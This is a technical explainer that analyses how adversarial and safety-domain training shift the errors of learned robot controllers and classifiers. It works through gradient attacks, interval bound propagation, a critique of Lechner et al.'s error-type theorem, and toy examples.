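# How adversarial training changes the errors that learned controllers make

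## Adversarial training and the kinds of error a controller makes

Adversarial training fits a neural network to the worst inputs that an adversary can produce within a set limit, whereas ordinary training uses the recorded inputs unchanged. In 2013 and 2014 researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture, and training on such altered pictures became a common remedy. Engineers later tried the method on controllers (also called policies), the functions that map what a robot, a car or a game-playing program observes to what it does. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) claimed that adversarial training leaves robots with three kinds of error, which they named transient, systematic and conditional.

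### How a controller learns

The robot in that study follows a person at a distance of about one metre. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 541 directions, and a neural network turns those measurements into one of seven commands: stay, forward, backward, or a forward or backward move with a turn to the left or right. The robot then moves a little, the rangefinder takes a new scan, and the network issues the next command. The network has to learn from data what a pair of legs looks like in a laser scan.

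Demonstrations are one source of training data. A person steers the robot, a computer stores each scan with the command the person chose, and training adjusts the network until its commands match the stored ones. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary prediction from examples. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how one early mistake by a controller trained this way can carry the robot into situations that hardly occur in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

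Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. At each step the system is in some state $s$ (positions, speeds), the controller picks an action $a$, and the system moves to a new state and yields a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ chooses every action, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the rest. The aim of training is to find a policy with high value. Since there is no recorded correct action to compare against, the natural measure of an action's error is how much lower its return is than that of the best action available in that state.

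### Training on the worst case

For a network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, training samples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $L$ that grows as the output departs from the correct one, standard training minimises the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the sum:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

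The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the adversary may make to an input. The usual measure for images and laser scans is the maximum norm, which allows every pixel or reading to shift by up to $\varepsilon$. In the min-max form, the inner maximisation is the attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this form central to adversarial training and traced it to Abraham Wald's work on robust optimisation.

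Adversarial training keeps the correct output $y_i$ fixed while it perturbs the input. This is harmless if every scan within the budget requires the same command. But if two scans that require different commands are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their neighbourhoods overlap, and no controller can be correct throughout both.

Lechner and colleagues also wanted guarantees that have nothing to do with small changes to recorded scans, so they replaced the neighbourhoods by arbitrary sets of inputs $D_j$, each with a required output $z_j$. A set of this sort is a safety domain. One example is the set of all scans with an object less than 20 centimetres in front of the robot, for which the output must not be a forward move. Their objective adds the worst case on $k$ such sets to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

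$$\min_\theta \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \max_{\tilde{x}\in D_j} L\big(z_j, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size in reasonable time, so everything depends on how one approximates it. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every reading by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

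$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\theta(x))\big)$$

It is easiest to see why such small shifts do so much damage in a linear function of the 541 readings. Suppose each weight has magnitude 0.1 and the budget is one centimetre. Shifts that all move the output in the same direction change it by $541 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.54$. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically change it by about 0.02. The method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the linear approximation it uses.

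Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step moves the point back inside the allowed set $S$ if it has strayed outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\theta(x^t))\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_S$ maps a point to the nearest point in $S$. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The search can still miss errors, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). In their example, 200 steps and 10 restarts found no way to make a network misread a handwritten eight, but exhaustive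 search found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a two.

Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues study, comes at the maximum from above. It starts with a box that contains every allowed input and computes, layer by layer, a box that must contain every possible output of that layer. If a box has centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ (one number per coordinate), then a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ gives

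$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and an increasing activation function simply acts on the two ends of each interval. Take two neighbouring readings of 1.0 and 0.5 metres, a budget of 0.1, and a unit that subtracts the second from the first. The new centre is 0.5 and the new half-width 0.2, so the difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which is exactly right. But if a later layer subtracts two copies of that difference from each other, the true result is always zero, and the method, which has lost track of the fact that the copies move together, returns an interval from −0.4 to 0.4. At the last layer one gives the correct command its lowest possible score and every other command its highest, and computes the loss from those. The result is a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, at the cost of about two passes through the network. Training that minimises such a bound is certified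 training. The looseness matters less than the example suggests, because training on the bound pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, Gowal and colleagues cut the verified error rate from a previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%.

Gradient methods find a loss that some allowed input reaches, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while the interval method gives an upper bound. A controller trained against gradient attacks may therefore still fail on allowed inputs that the search never found. Certified training rules out these failures wherever it succeeds, but it can also use some of the network's capacity to prevent outputs that no allowed input would have produced. We should therefore not expect the two methods to leave the same errors.

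The two objectives are measured separately. Nominal performance is how well a controller does with no adversary present, and robust performance is how well it does while an adversary acts within its budget. For classifiers, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) defines robust accuracy as the share of samples that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed.

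### What the adversary may change

In the formulas above, the adversary alters what the controller observes. But a controller acts on a physical system, so the adversary can also interfere elsewhere. We can write the system's motion as $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$ with $a_t = \pi(s_t)$.

An adversary that perturbs observations changes the second equation to $a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t)$ with $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$. This corrupts only the scan. The person is still standing one metre ahead, and the right command is unchanged.

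An adversary that applies forces adds a disturbance $w_t$ to the robot's motion, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, w_t)$. The disturbance can be a push, a gust or an unexpected load. The sensor readings are now accurate, but the same command moves the robot somewhere else, so stronger corrections may help a controller that is likely to be pushed.

An opponent enters the dynamics in much the same place, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, b_t)$, but its action $b_t$ comes from another policy that reacts to the state and may follow a plan over many steps. The rules of the game or the abilities of the opponent's body usually limit what it can do, rather than a distance $\varepsilon$.

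The 2021 claim applies only to perturbed observations. It may not extend to adversarial forces or opponents, because the best action then depends on the adversary.

### Transient, systematic and conditional error

Lechner and colleagues define their three kinds of error using a threshold $\eta > 0$ on the loss and a set $\mathbb{D}$ of possible inputs paired with their correct outputs. The set is finite because sensors and motors have finite precision.

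A transient error is a single point $(x', y')$ with $L(y', f_\theta(x')) > \eta$ while every other point within some radius $\rho$ of it has a loss below $\eta$. (The original definition writes $\varepsilon$ for this radius too, but it has nothing to do with the adversary's budget.) A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ at every point of $\mathbb{D}$. A conditional error is a region $\mathcal{D}$ of $\mathbb{D}$ on which the average loss exceeds $\eta$, while the average over the rest stays below it:

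$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big] > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^c}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big] < \eta$$

A one-dimensional version of the robot illustrates the difference. Its only reading is the distance to the person, which the sensor rounds to the nearest 0.2 metres. Its forward speed, in metres per second, should equal that distance minus one. The loss is the absolute error in speed, and $\eta$ is 0.1.

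| Reading (m) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct speed | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Transient error | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Systematic error | −0.28 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Conditional error | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All three faulty controllers have the same average error, but they behave differently when the robot drives towards a person standing still 1.6 metres away. The correct controller stops at 1.1 metres, the first point at which the reading rounds to 1.0. With the transient error, the reading drops to 1.2 at 1.3 metres, the robot reverses, the reading returns to 1.4, and the robot jitters there indefinitely. With the systematic error, the robot settles around 0.9 metres, and with the conditional error around 0.7,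 which is uncomfortably close. If the robot had started at 0.6 metres and backed away, the transient error would have had no effect, because the robot would never have reached the distance where the reading is wrong.

The definitions are loose, and all of them depend on $\eta$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 removes the systematic error in the table, though the controller has not changed. Lechner and colleagues treat the transient error as a conditional error whose region is a single point, and the systematic error as one whose region is everything (which leaves nothing outside to average over). Almost any imperfect controller has a conditional error in this sense, because the region can be defined as the set of inputs whose loss exceeds $\eta$. The definition then holds as long as some other input has a loss below $\eta$. The label is informative only if the region is fixed beforehand on other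 grounds, for instance as everything outside the safety domains.

### Why an average hides the pattern

The toy robot was designed to show this effect, but it also occurs with driving models in simulation. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images and compared each model's error on recorded drives with its success when it drove by itself. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

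Codevilla and colleagues reasoned that errors which vary randomly from moment to moment cause slight swerving around the right path, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. They therefore summed the errors over several successive steps, but this measure correlated with success no better than plain absolute error. Testing on views away from the expert's path helped a good deal. When they added two side cameras to the test recordings, the correlation for squared error rose to 0.77.

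A later study found the problem was worse in harder traffic. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 model variants on longer routes and scored them on infractions and distance covered. Two error measures that had done fairly well in 2018 correlated with the driving score at 0.22 and 0.56. Part of their explanation is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it gives little weight to the moments that matter. Another part is that squared error is the same for a harmless deviation and a fatal one of equal size, such as a merge into an empty lane and a merge into an occupied one.

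The rest of the explanation is that a controller runs in a closed loop, so its output changes its next input. A classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify the difference in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a controller errs with probability $p$ on the states that the demonstrator visits, its extra loss over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2 p$, and in some problems it does. With $p = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows an extra loss of 100, as much as being wrong at every step, whereas the controller would average one error per run if its errors did not affect later inputs. The growth is linear in $T$ if training covers the states that the controller reaches and a single wrong action is easy to recover from.

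The worst case is even more severe for continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. In these systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator still exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid this. But running in closed loop does not always make errors worse. According to *Tune to Learn* (2026), robot policies with a higher training loss often perform better in closed loop, because the soft motor settings that make commands harder to predict also absorb the errors. The paper's proof assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, so it does not cover a lasting bias. Experiments in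 *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) suggest that compounding errors may not fully explain why policies that commit to several actions at once often beat those that react at every step.

### More errors, or errors in other places

The claim that adversarial training harms controllers can therefore mean that it causes more errors, which lowers nominal performance, or that it concentrates errors on particular inputs, situations or actions, whether or not the total changes.

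Adversarial training has mixed effects on the total error of image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered a digit classifier's error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The 2022 paper by Lechner and colleagues cites accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, of about 96% for standard training and 89% for a leading robust method. Accuracy falls in many cases, but this loss does not follow from the min-max objective alone.

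It is harder to show that adversarial training moves errors, because a controller that makes more errors for any reason will usually make more of them in difficult places too. A fair test would compare where an adversarially trained controller goes wrong with where a standard controller with the same average error does, perhaps one trained on less data. The 2021 argument relies instead on a theorem that the expected loss outside the safety domains is at least as high as the loss inside them.

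## A proof that errors gather outside the protected inputs

The theorem applies to safety-domain training, in which Lechner and colleagues combine the standard training loss with the worst-case loss on the safety domains, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, this is standard training. A larger $\lambda$ moves the minimum towards parameters that fit the demonstrations less closely but have a lower worst-case loss in the domains. A domain can be far larger than the neighbourhood of one scan. The 20-centimetre domain, for example, includes scans of rooms the robot has never entered.

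Adversarial training is the special case of safety-domain training in which each domain $D_i$ consists of the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded input $x_i$, the required output $z_i$ is the recorded command $y_i$, and there are no ordinary samples. Only the second term of the objective then remains, and it equals the adversarial training objective times $\lambda$. This constant factor does not change which weights are best. Because of this reduction, which is Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues present their results on safety domains as results on adversarial training too.

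### Training until the worst case is low enough

The training procedure, Algorithm 1, has a threshold $\delta$ for the worst-case loss and a minimum number of rounds $i_{\min}$. Each round draws a batch of demonstrations and a batch of domains, computes the gradient of the two-part loss, and moves the weights a small step against it. The algorithm then computes the safety bound, the largest worst-case loss over all $k$ domains. The aim is a network whose safety bound is at most $\delta$.

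The loop condition in the preprint does not achieve this. Training continues while $i < i_{\min}$ *and* the safety bound exceeds $\delta$, so it stops as soon as either condition fails. Suppose the minimum is 100 rounds and $\delta$ is 0.1. Training would stop after round 100 even with a bound of 3, and after round 1 if the bound were already 0.09. With "or" in place of "and", it would continue until at least 100 rounds had passed and the bound had fallen to 0.1. Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), has the same "and", but he explains in the text that training should continue until the bound over all domains is below the threshold. The theorem requires the condition explained in the text, because its proof uses $\delta$ as a limit on the loss inside the domains.

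The theorem also requires the safety bound to be a true upper bound. Interval bound propagation provides one, so the theorem covers certified training. It covers training against gradient attacks only where the attack finds the maximum, which is not guaranteed.

### The proof, line by line

Lechner and colleagues assume that the average loss on the training samples is no higher than the expected loss on the whole data distribution. This is usually true, since networks fit the data they have seen better than new data. They also assume that the domains are bounded sets of inputs and that the samples do not conflict with the domains, so $y_i = z_j$ whenever a sample $x_i$ lies in $D_j$. Theorem 1 also assumes that $\delta$ is a lower bound on the total training loss, which includes both parts of the objective. This excludes tasks so easy that the network can fit them almost perfectly.

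Write $D$ for all the safety domains taken together. The theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x)) \mid x\in D\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x)) \mid x\notin D\big]$$

The proof bounds the left side from above by $\delta$ and the right side from below by $\delta$. For an input $x$ in domain $D_i$,

$$L(y,f_\theta(x)) \le \max_{\tilde x\in D_i} L(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)) \le \max_j \max_{\tilde x\in D_j} L(z_j,f_\theta(\tilde x)) \le \delta$$

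The first inequality holds because $x$ is one of the inputs the maximum runs over, and its correct output $y$ equals $z_i$. The second holds because the worst domain is at least as bad as any other. The third is the stopping rule. The preprint has an equals sign there, but training may stop below the threshold. If every loss in $D$ is at most $\delta$, so is their average.

For inputs outside the domains, the proof has only two steps:

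$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x)) \mid x\notin D\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)) \;\ge\; \delta$$

Lechner and colleagues take the first step from the assumption about generalisation and the second from the assumption about $\delta$. Neither step follows.

### Faults in the second half, and a repair

The second step uses $\delta$ as a lower bound on the data loss alone, but the theorem assumes this bound only for the total loss. With a data loss of 0.05, a worst-case loss of 0.08, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the total is 0.13, which is above $\delta$ as the theorem requires. The worst-case loss is below $\delta$, so training may stop. But the data loss is only half of $\delta$, so the bound used in the second step does not hold.

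The theorem can be false with these numbers. One counterexample is a controller that can output only one constant speed. One sixth of the data lie in a safety domain, where the correct speed is 0, and elsewhere the correct speed is 0.124 metres per second. The best standard fit is 0.124. Safety-domain training lowers the speed step by step from there, and it can stop at 0.08, where the worst case in the domain has just fallen below 0.1. The average loss is then 0.08 inside the domain and 0.044 outside, so the data loss is 0.05. Every stated assumption holds (no constant speed brings the total below 0.103), but the loss is higher inside the domain than outside.

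The other fault is in the first step, which applies the assumption about generalisation to the outside region alone, although that assumption concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution. If a network's expected loss is high because it does badly inside the domains, its loss outside them might well be lower than the training loss.

Both faults disappear if one assumes that $\delta$ is a lower bound on the data loss. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that fall inside the domains, and let $E_{\text{in}}$, $E_{\text{out}}$ and $E$ be the expected losses inside, outside and overall. Then $E = pE_{\text{in}} + (1-p)E_{\text{out}}$. Since $E_{\text{in}} \le \delta$, and now $E \ge \delta$ as well,

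$$E_{\text{out}} = \frac{E - pE_{\text{in}}}{1-p} \ge \frac{\delta - p\delta}{1-p} = \delta$$

A correct theorem can be proved, but it is modest. If the worst loss inside a region is below the overall average loss, then the average loss outside the region must be higher than the average inside. This holds for any function, however it was obtained. Applying the theorem to adversarial training therefore depends entirely on the new assumption that training brings the worst-case loss in the domains below the average loss on the data.

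The repaired proof also does not cover ordinary adversarial training, where every recorded input lies in its own domain. Each recorded input therefore has a loss of at most $\delta$, and so does the average over all of them. The proof requires that average to be at least $\delta$, which is possible only if every recorded input has a loss of exactly $\delta$. One could instead assume directly that the expected loss on new inputs exceeds $\delta$. The inequality would then mean that the network does worse on unfamiliar inputs than near the recorded ones, which is also true of a standard network that has overfitted.

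### What the first half needs from the labels

The first half of the proof is sound when each domain has a single required output and that output is correct for every input the robot could meet there. Lechner and colleagues state this condition only for the samples $(x_i, y_i)$, and on their robot it fails even for those, because the required output can be any of four commands (stay or one of three backward moves). A natural loss for such a set is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to the permitted commands. If the network gives 99% to "backward" and 1% to "stay" when "stay" is correct, the loss on the safety domain is zero, because all the probability is on permitted commands, but the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The guarantee rules out only forward moves, so the theorem does not limit the network's mistakes among the four permitted commands.

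Two domains can also conflict when no sample conflicts with a domain. Suppose the robot should stand still within one metre of an obstacle and drive at 2 metres per second beyond that, and the data contain one sample at 0.90 metres and one at 1.05. With a budget of 0.1 metres, neither sample lies in the other's domain, so the assumption holds. But the domains overlap between 0.95 and 1.00 metres, and any speed there differs from one sample's correct speed by at least 1 metre per second. If $\delta$ is below 1 metre per second, the corrected version of Algorithm 1 never stops.

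### One network or two training methods

If the loss outside the domains is strictly higher than the loss inside, the outside region is a conditional error for every threshold $\eta$ between the two. Lechner and colleagues use this step to claim, in their theorem's title, that safety-domain training "tend[s] to cause conditional errors". But a causal claim requires comparing a network trained with the safety domains to one trained without them, and the inequality only compares one network's losses in two regions. The invented losses below illustrate the difference.

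| Training | Average loss inside | Average loss outside |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Safety-domain, case A | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Safety-domain, case B | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The inequality holds in every row, including the one for standard training. In case A, safety-domain training reduced errors everywhere, while in case B it reduced them inside the domains and increased them outside. Only case B fits the claim, but Theorem 1 does not distinguish the two cases. This matters for the robot because scans with an object right in front of it are in some respects easy to recognise, so a standard controller might make fewer errors on them than on other scans.

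### Why the errors should lie near the boundary

Implication 1 does compare two training methods. It concerns samples on which a network trained with safety domains has a higher expected loss than a standard one, and its heading places them near the boundaries of the domains. Lechner and colleagues derive it from two more assumptions. Locality means that the loss at one training sample is roughly independent of the loss at any other sample more than a distance $K$ away:

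$$\|x_1-x_2\|>K \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y_1,f_\theta(x_1))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[L(y_1,f_\theta(x_1)) \mid L(y_2,f_\theta(x_2))\big]$$

Training stability means that two trained networks have about the same expected loss at any given sample, so retraining alone does not create errors.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a sample has a higher expected loss with the safety domains than without them, and that it lies more than $K$ away from every point of every domain. By locality, the domains do not affect the loss there, so by stability, retraining without them leaves the expected loss at the sample unchanged. But training without domains is standard training, so the loss with the domains is no higher than the loss without them, which contradicts the assumption. The sample must therefore lie within $K$ of some domain.

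The preprint has the distances the wrong way round. Its formula puts the affected samples at a distance of *at least* $K$ from all the domains, contrary to its heading, and its proof starts from a sample closer than $K$ but then uses locality, which only applies beyond $K$. The corrected statement is that each affected sample is at most $K$ from at least one point of one domain. Reversing the inequality alone would require the sample to be that close to every point of every domain, which is possible for hardly any sample.

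The proof depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Locality is defined by whether two losses vary together across networks trained by the same method, but the proof requires that adding or removing a domain leave distant losses unchanged. Two losses could vary independently across training runs and still both rise when the designer adds a safety domain. Stability has a similar problem. If it applies only to networks trained in the same way, it does not cover the switch from safety-domain training to standard training. If it applies to networks trained in different ways, it implies that safety domains never change the loss at any sample, which would rule out the effect the proof is meant to explain.

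Lechner and colleagues also derive from Theorem 1 that the affected samples lie outside the domains. But the theorem is an inequality between averages, so it cannot establish this for any single sample. For example, with $\delta = 0.1$, the loss at one input inside a domain could rise from 0.01 under standard training to 0.05 under safety-domain training.

The result also leaves the size of $K$ open, since it shows only that *some* $K > 0$ exists. Sensor readings have a finite range, so one can always choose a $K$ larger than the distance between any two scans, and then every sample is "near" a domain. Implication 1 is informative only if $K$ is small compared with the spread of the data, which has to be measured. It does predict that a controller forbidden to drive forward at 20 centimetres will hesitate at 30 or 40, and this is worth testing. The robot's failures during forward driving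 are at least compatible with this prediction.

### Transient and systematic errors

For the other two kinds of error, Lechner and colleagues rely on Proposition 2, which classes both as special cases of conditional error. They conclude that adversarial training, with its many small domains spread over all the data, can lead to both. That conclusion does not follow, because a proof that adversarial training can lead to conditional errors does not show that it can lead to either special case.

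Deriving a transient error would require finding an isolated input with a high loss and showing that the loss is low all around it. Theorem 1 concerns only the average over everything outside the domains. The network might go wrong in thin gaps between the neighbourhoods of recorded inputs, but the proof does not show that the loss spikes there. The proof can even rule out systematic errors. Successful training with single required outputs keeps every loss inside the domains at or below $\delta$. If at least one data point lies in a domain, then for any $\eta \ge \delta$ the loss cannot exceed $\eta$ at every data point.

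Lechner kept safety-domain training and the names of the three error types in his thesis, but left out Theorem 1, Implication 1 and Proposition 2, and based his conclusions about error patterns on experiments. He also changed two definitions. A transient error can now have some width, because the loss has to be low only in a ring around the point. Systematic error is now measured by the average loss divided by the largest loss. For the three faulty controllers in the earlier table of distances and speeds, this ratio is 0.17 for the transient error, 0.5 for the conditional error and 1 for the systematic error. The ratio does not depend on a threshold, but it also does not reflect how large the errors are, so a robot that is always one millimetre per second too fast has a ratio of 1. Under this definition, a systematic error is no longer a kind of conditional error, so that part of Proposition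 2 no longer holds.

### A braking controller

The proof does not show that safety domains push errors outwards, but they could do so through a simple mechanism. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle $x$ metres away. Its correct speed is 0 when $x$ is below 1, and 2 metres per second beyond that. The controller cannot follow this jump, because its speed can change by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of distance. The total error is the area between the controller's curve and the correct one, which counts all distances equally.

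Let $a$ be the controller's speed at exactly one metre. To keep the error small, its speed should fall as steeply as possible from $a$ to 0 on the near side, and climb as steeply as possible from $a$ to 2 on the far side. Both errors then form triangles. For $a$ between 0 and 1, their areas are

$$E_{\text{in}} = \frac{a^2}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2-a)^2}{2}$$

Standard training minimises the sum, which is smallest at $a = 1$. There, the speed equals the distance up to two metres, and the error is 0.5 on each side.

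The zone below one metre now becomes a safety domain with a required speed of 0. The worst-case loss there is $a$, so the new objective is $E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}} + \lambda a$. Its derivative, $2a - 2 + \lambda$, is zero at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. The speed at one metre reaches 0 at $\lambda = 2$, and increasing the weight $\lambda$ further has no effect.

| $\lambda$ | Speed at 1 m | Error inside | Error outside | Total error |
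|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 2 or more | 0.0 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

In this example, training both moves errors and adds to them, and the two effects grow at different rates. The total error is $1 + \lambda^2/4$, which barely rises at first, while the error inside the zone falls immediately. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the error inside the zone has fallen by nearly a fifth and the total has risen by only 1%, so a designer who looked only at the total would miss the shift. At full strength, the total has doubled, and all of it lies between one and three metres. $K$ has a definite value here because no input more than two metres outside the zone is affected.

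The extra error makes the robot move more cautiously. Starting three metres from an obstacle, a robot with the correct speeds would get to 1.1 metres from it in just under one second. The standard controller takes about 1.1 seconds, but it is still moving at 1 metre per second when it enters the zone, and it keeps moving slowly towards the obstacle. With the safety domain at full strength, the robot takes about three seconds and never enters the zone. This controller is plainly better in an empty room, but it might hardly move in a narrow passage with obstacles on every side.

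This result depends on the slope limit. If the limit is raised from 1 to $L$, the triangles become narrower, and the total errors are $1/L$ for standard training and $2/L$ with zero speed in the zone. At $L = 10$ they are 0.1 and 0.2, and the errors outside the zone extend at most 20 centimetres past its boundary. The total is still twice as large, but the extra error is only $1/L$, which approaches zero as the limit rises. A controller that can change its speed abruptly satisfies the safety domain and also fits the rest of the data.

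Real networks have no fixed slope limit, but training can impose something like one. In interval bound propagation, every linear layer multiplies the width of the box by the size of its weights, so training for a narrow output box favours small weights and gentle slopes. Network size also matters. In their 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that about $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ samples, but fitting them smoothly takes at least $nd$ parameters when each sample has $d$ features. For the robot's 2,705 training scans of 541 readings each, $nd$ is about 1.46 million, while the robot's steering network has 361,127 parameters. In his thesis, Lechner infers that adversarial training of a network with fewer than $nd$ parameters must introduce errors somewhere in the data, but he makes no claim about where.

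## Exact results for classifiers: scarce data, small models and unequal classes

Research on classifiers shows more precisely where adversarial training puts errors, and it is relevant to any controller that chooses from a short list of commands. The person-following robot's controller, for instance, is a classifier with seven classes. Four mathematical results from 2018 to 2021 trace the difficulty of robust training to different causes: cues that an adversary can reverse, too little data, too small a network, and classes that are unequally hard. None of the models behind these results has a feedback loop, so the results describe single decisions, not a whole run.

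### Cues that an adversary can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

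A single weak feature barely predicts the class, but the average of all of them has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore relies on the weak features. An adversary with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature so that together they have exactly the distribution of the other class. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary.

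No classifier can do better on both counts. Take an input of class +1 whose strong feature is right. After the attack it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Unaltered inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy fails on at most a fifth of them, so it withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the remaining 95%, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In general, a standard accuracy of $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

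$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely only on the strong feature. On unperturbed inputs, the classifier then errs on exactly the 5% for which that feature indicates the wrong class. This result gives the error conditional on a region that can be specified in advance, which the theorem about safety domains could not do.

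Unlimited data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself. It arises only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong ($p < 1$) and the budget is large enough to make one class look like the other. A smaller budget can remove it. If $\eta$ is 0.06 and the budget is 0.03, the attacked average still lies three standard deviations on the correct side, and the weak features give 99.9% accuracy even under attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that another family of classifiers also loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

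### Too little data

Small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training finds a network that classifies every training image correctly, perturbed or not, but its accuracy on new images is 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for standard training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses a regression problem in which the best predictor is also robust to explain how this can happen.

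The task is to round a number to the nearest integer. Nearly all the data lie exactly on integers, and the rest lie slightly to either side. A straight line is right on every integer and slightly wrong beside it, and standard training finds this line from a handful of samples. Adversarial training requires the curve to be flat around each sample, so it has to fit a staircase. With 40 samples, some integers are missing from the data, and the staircase is wrong at those integers. With 25,000 samples, every integer is present, and the adversarially trained curve is more accurate than the standard one. The loss is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the difference.

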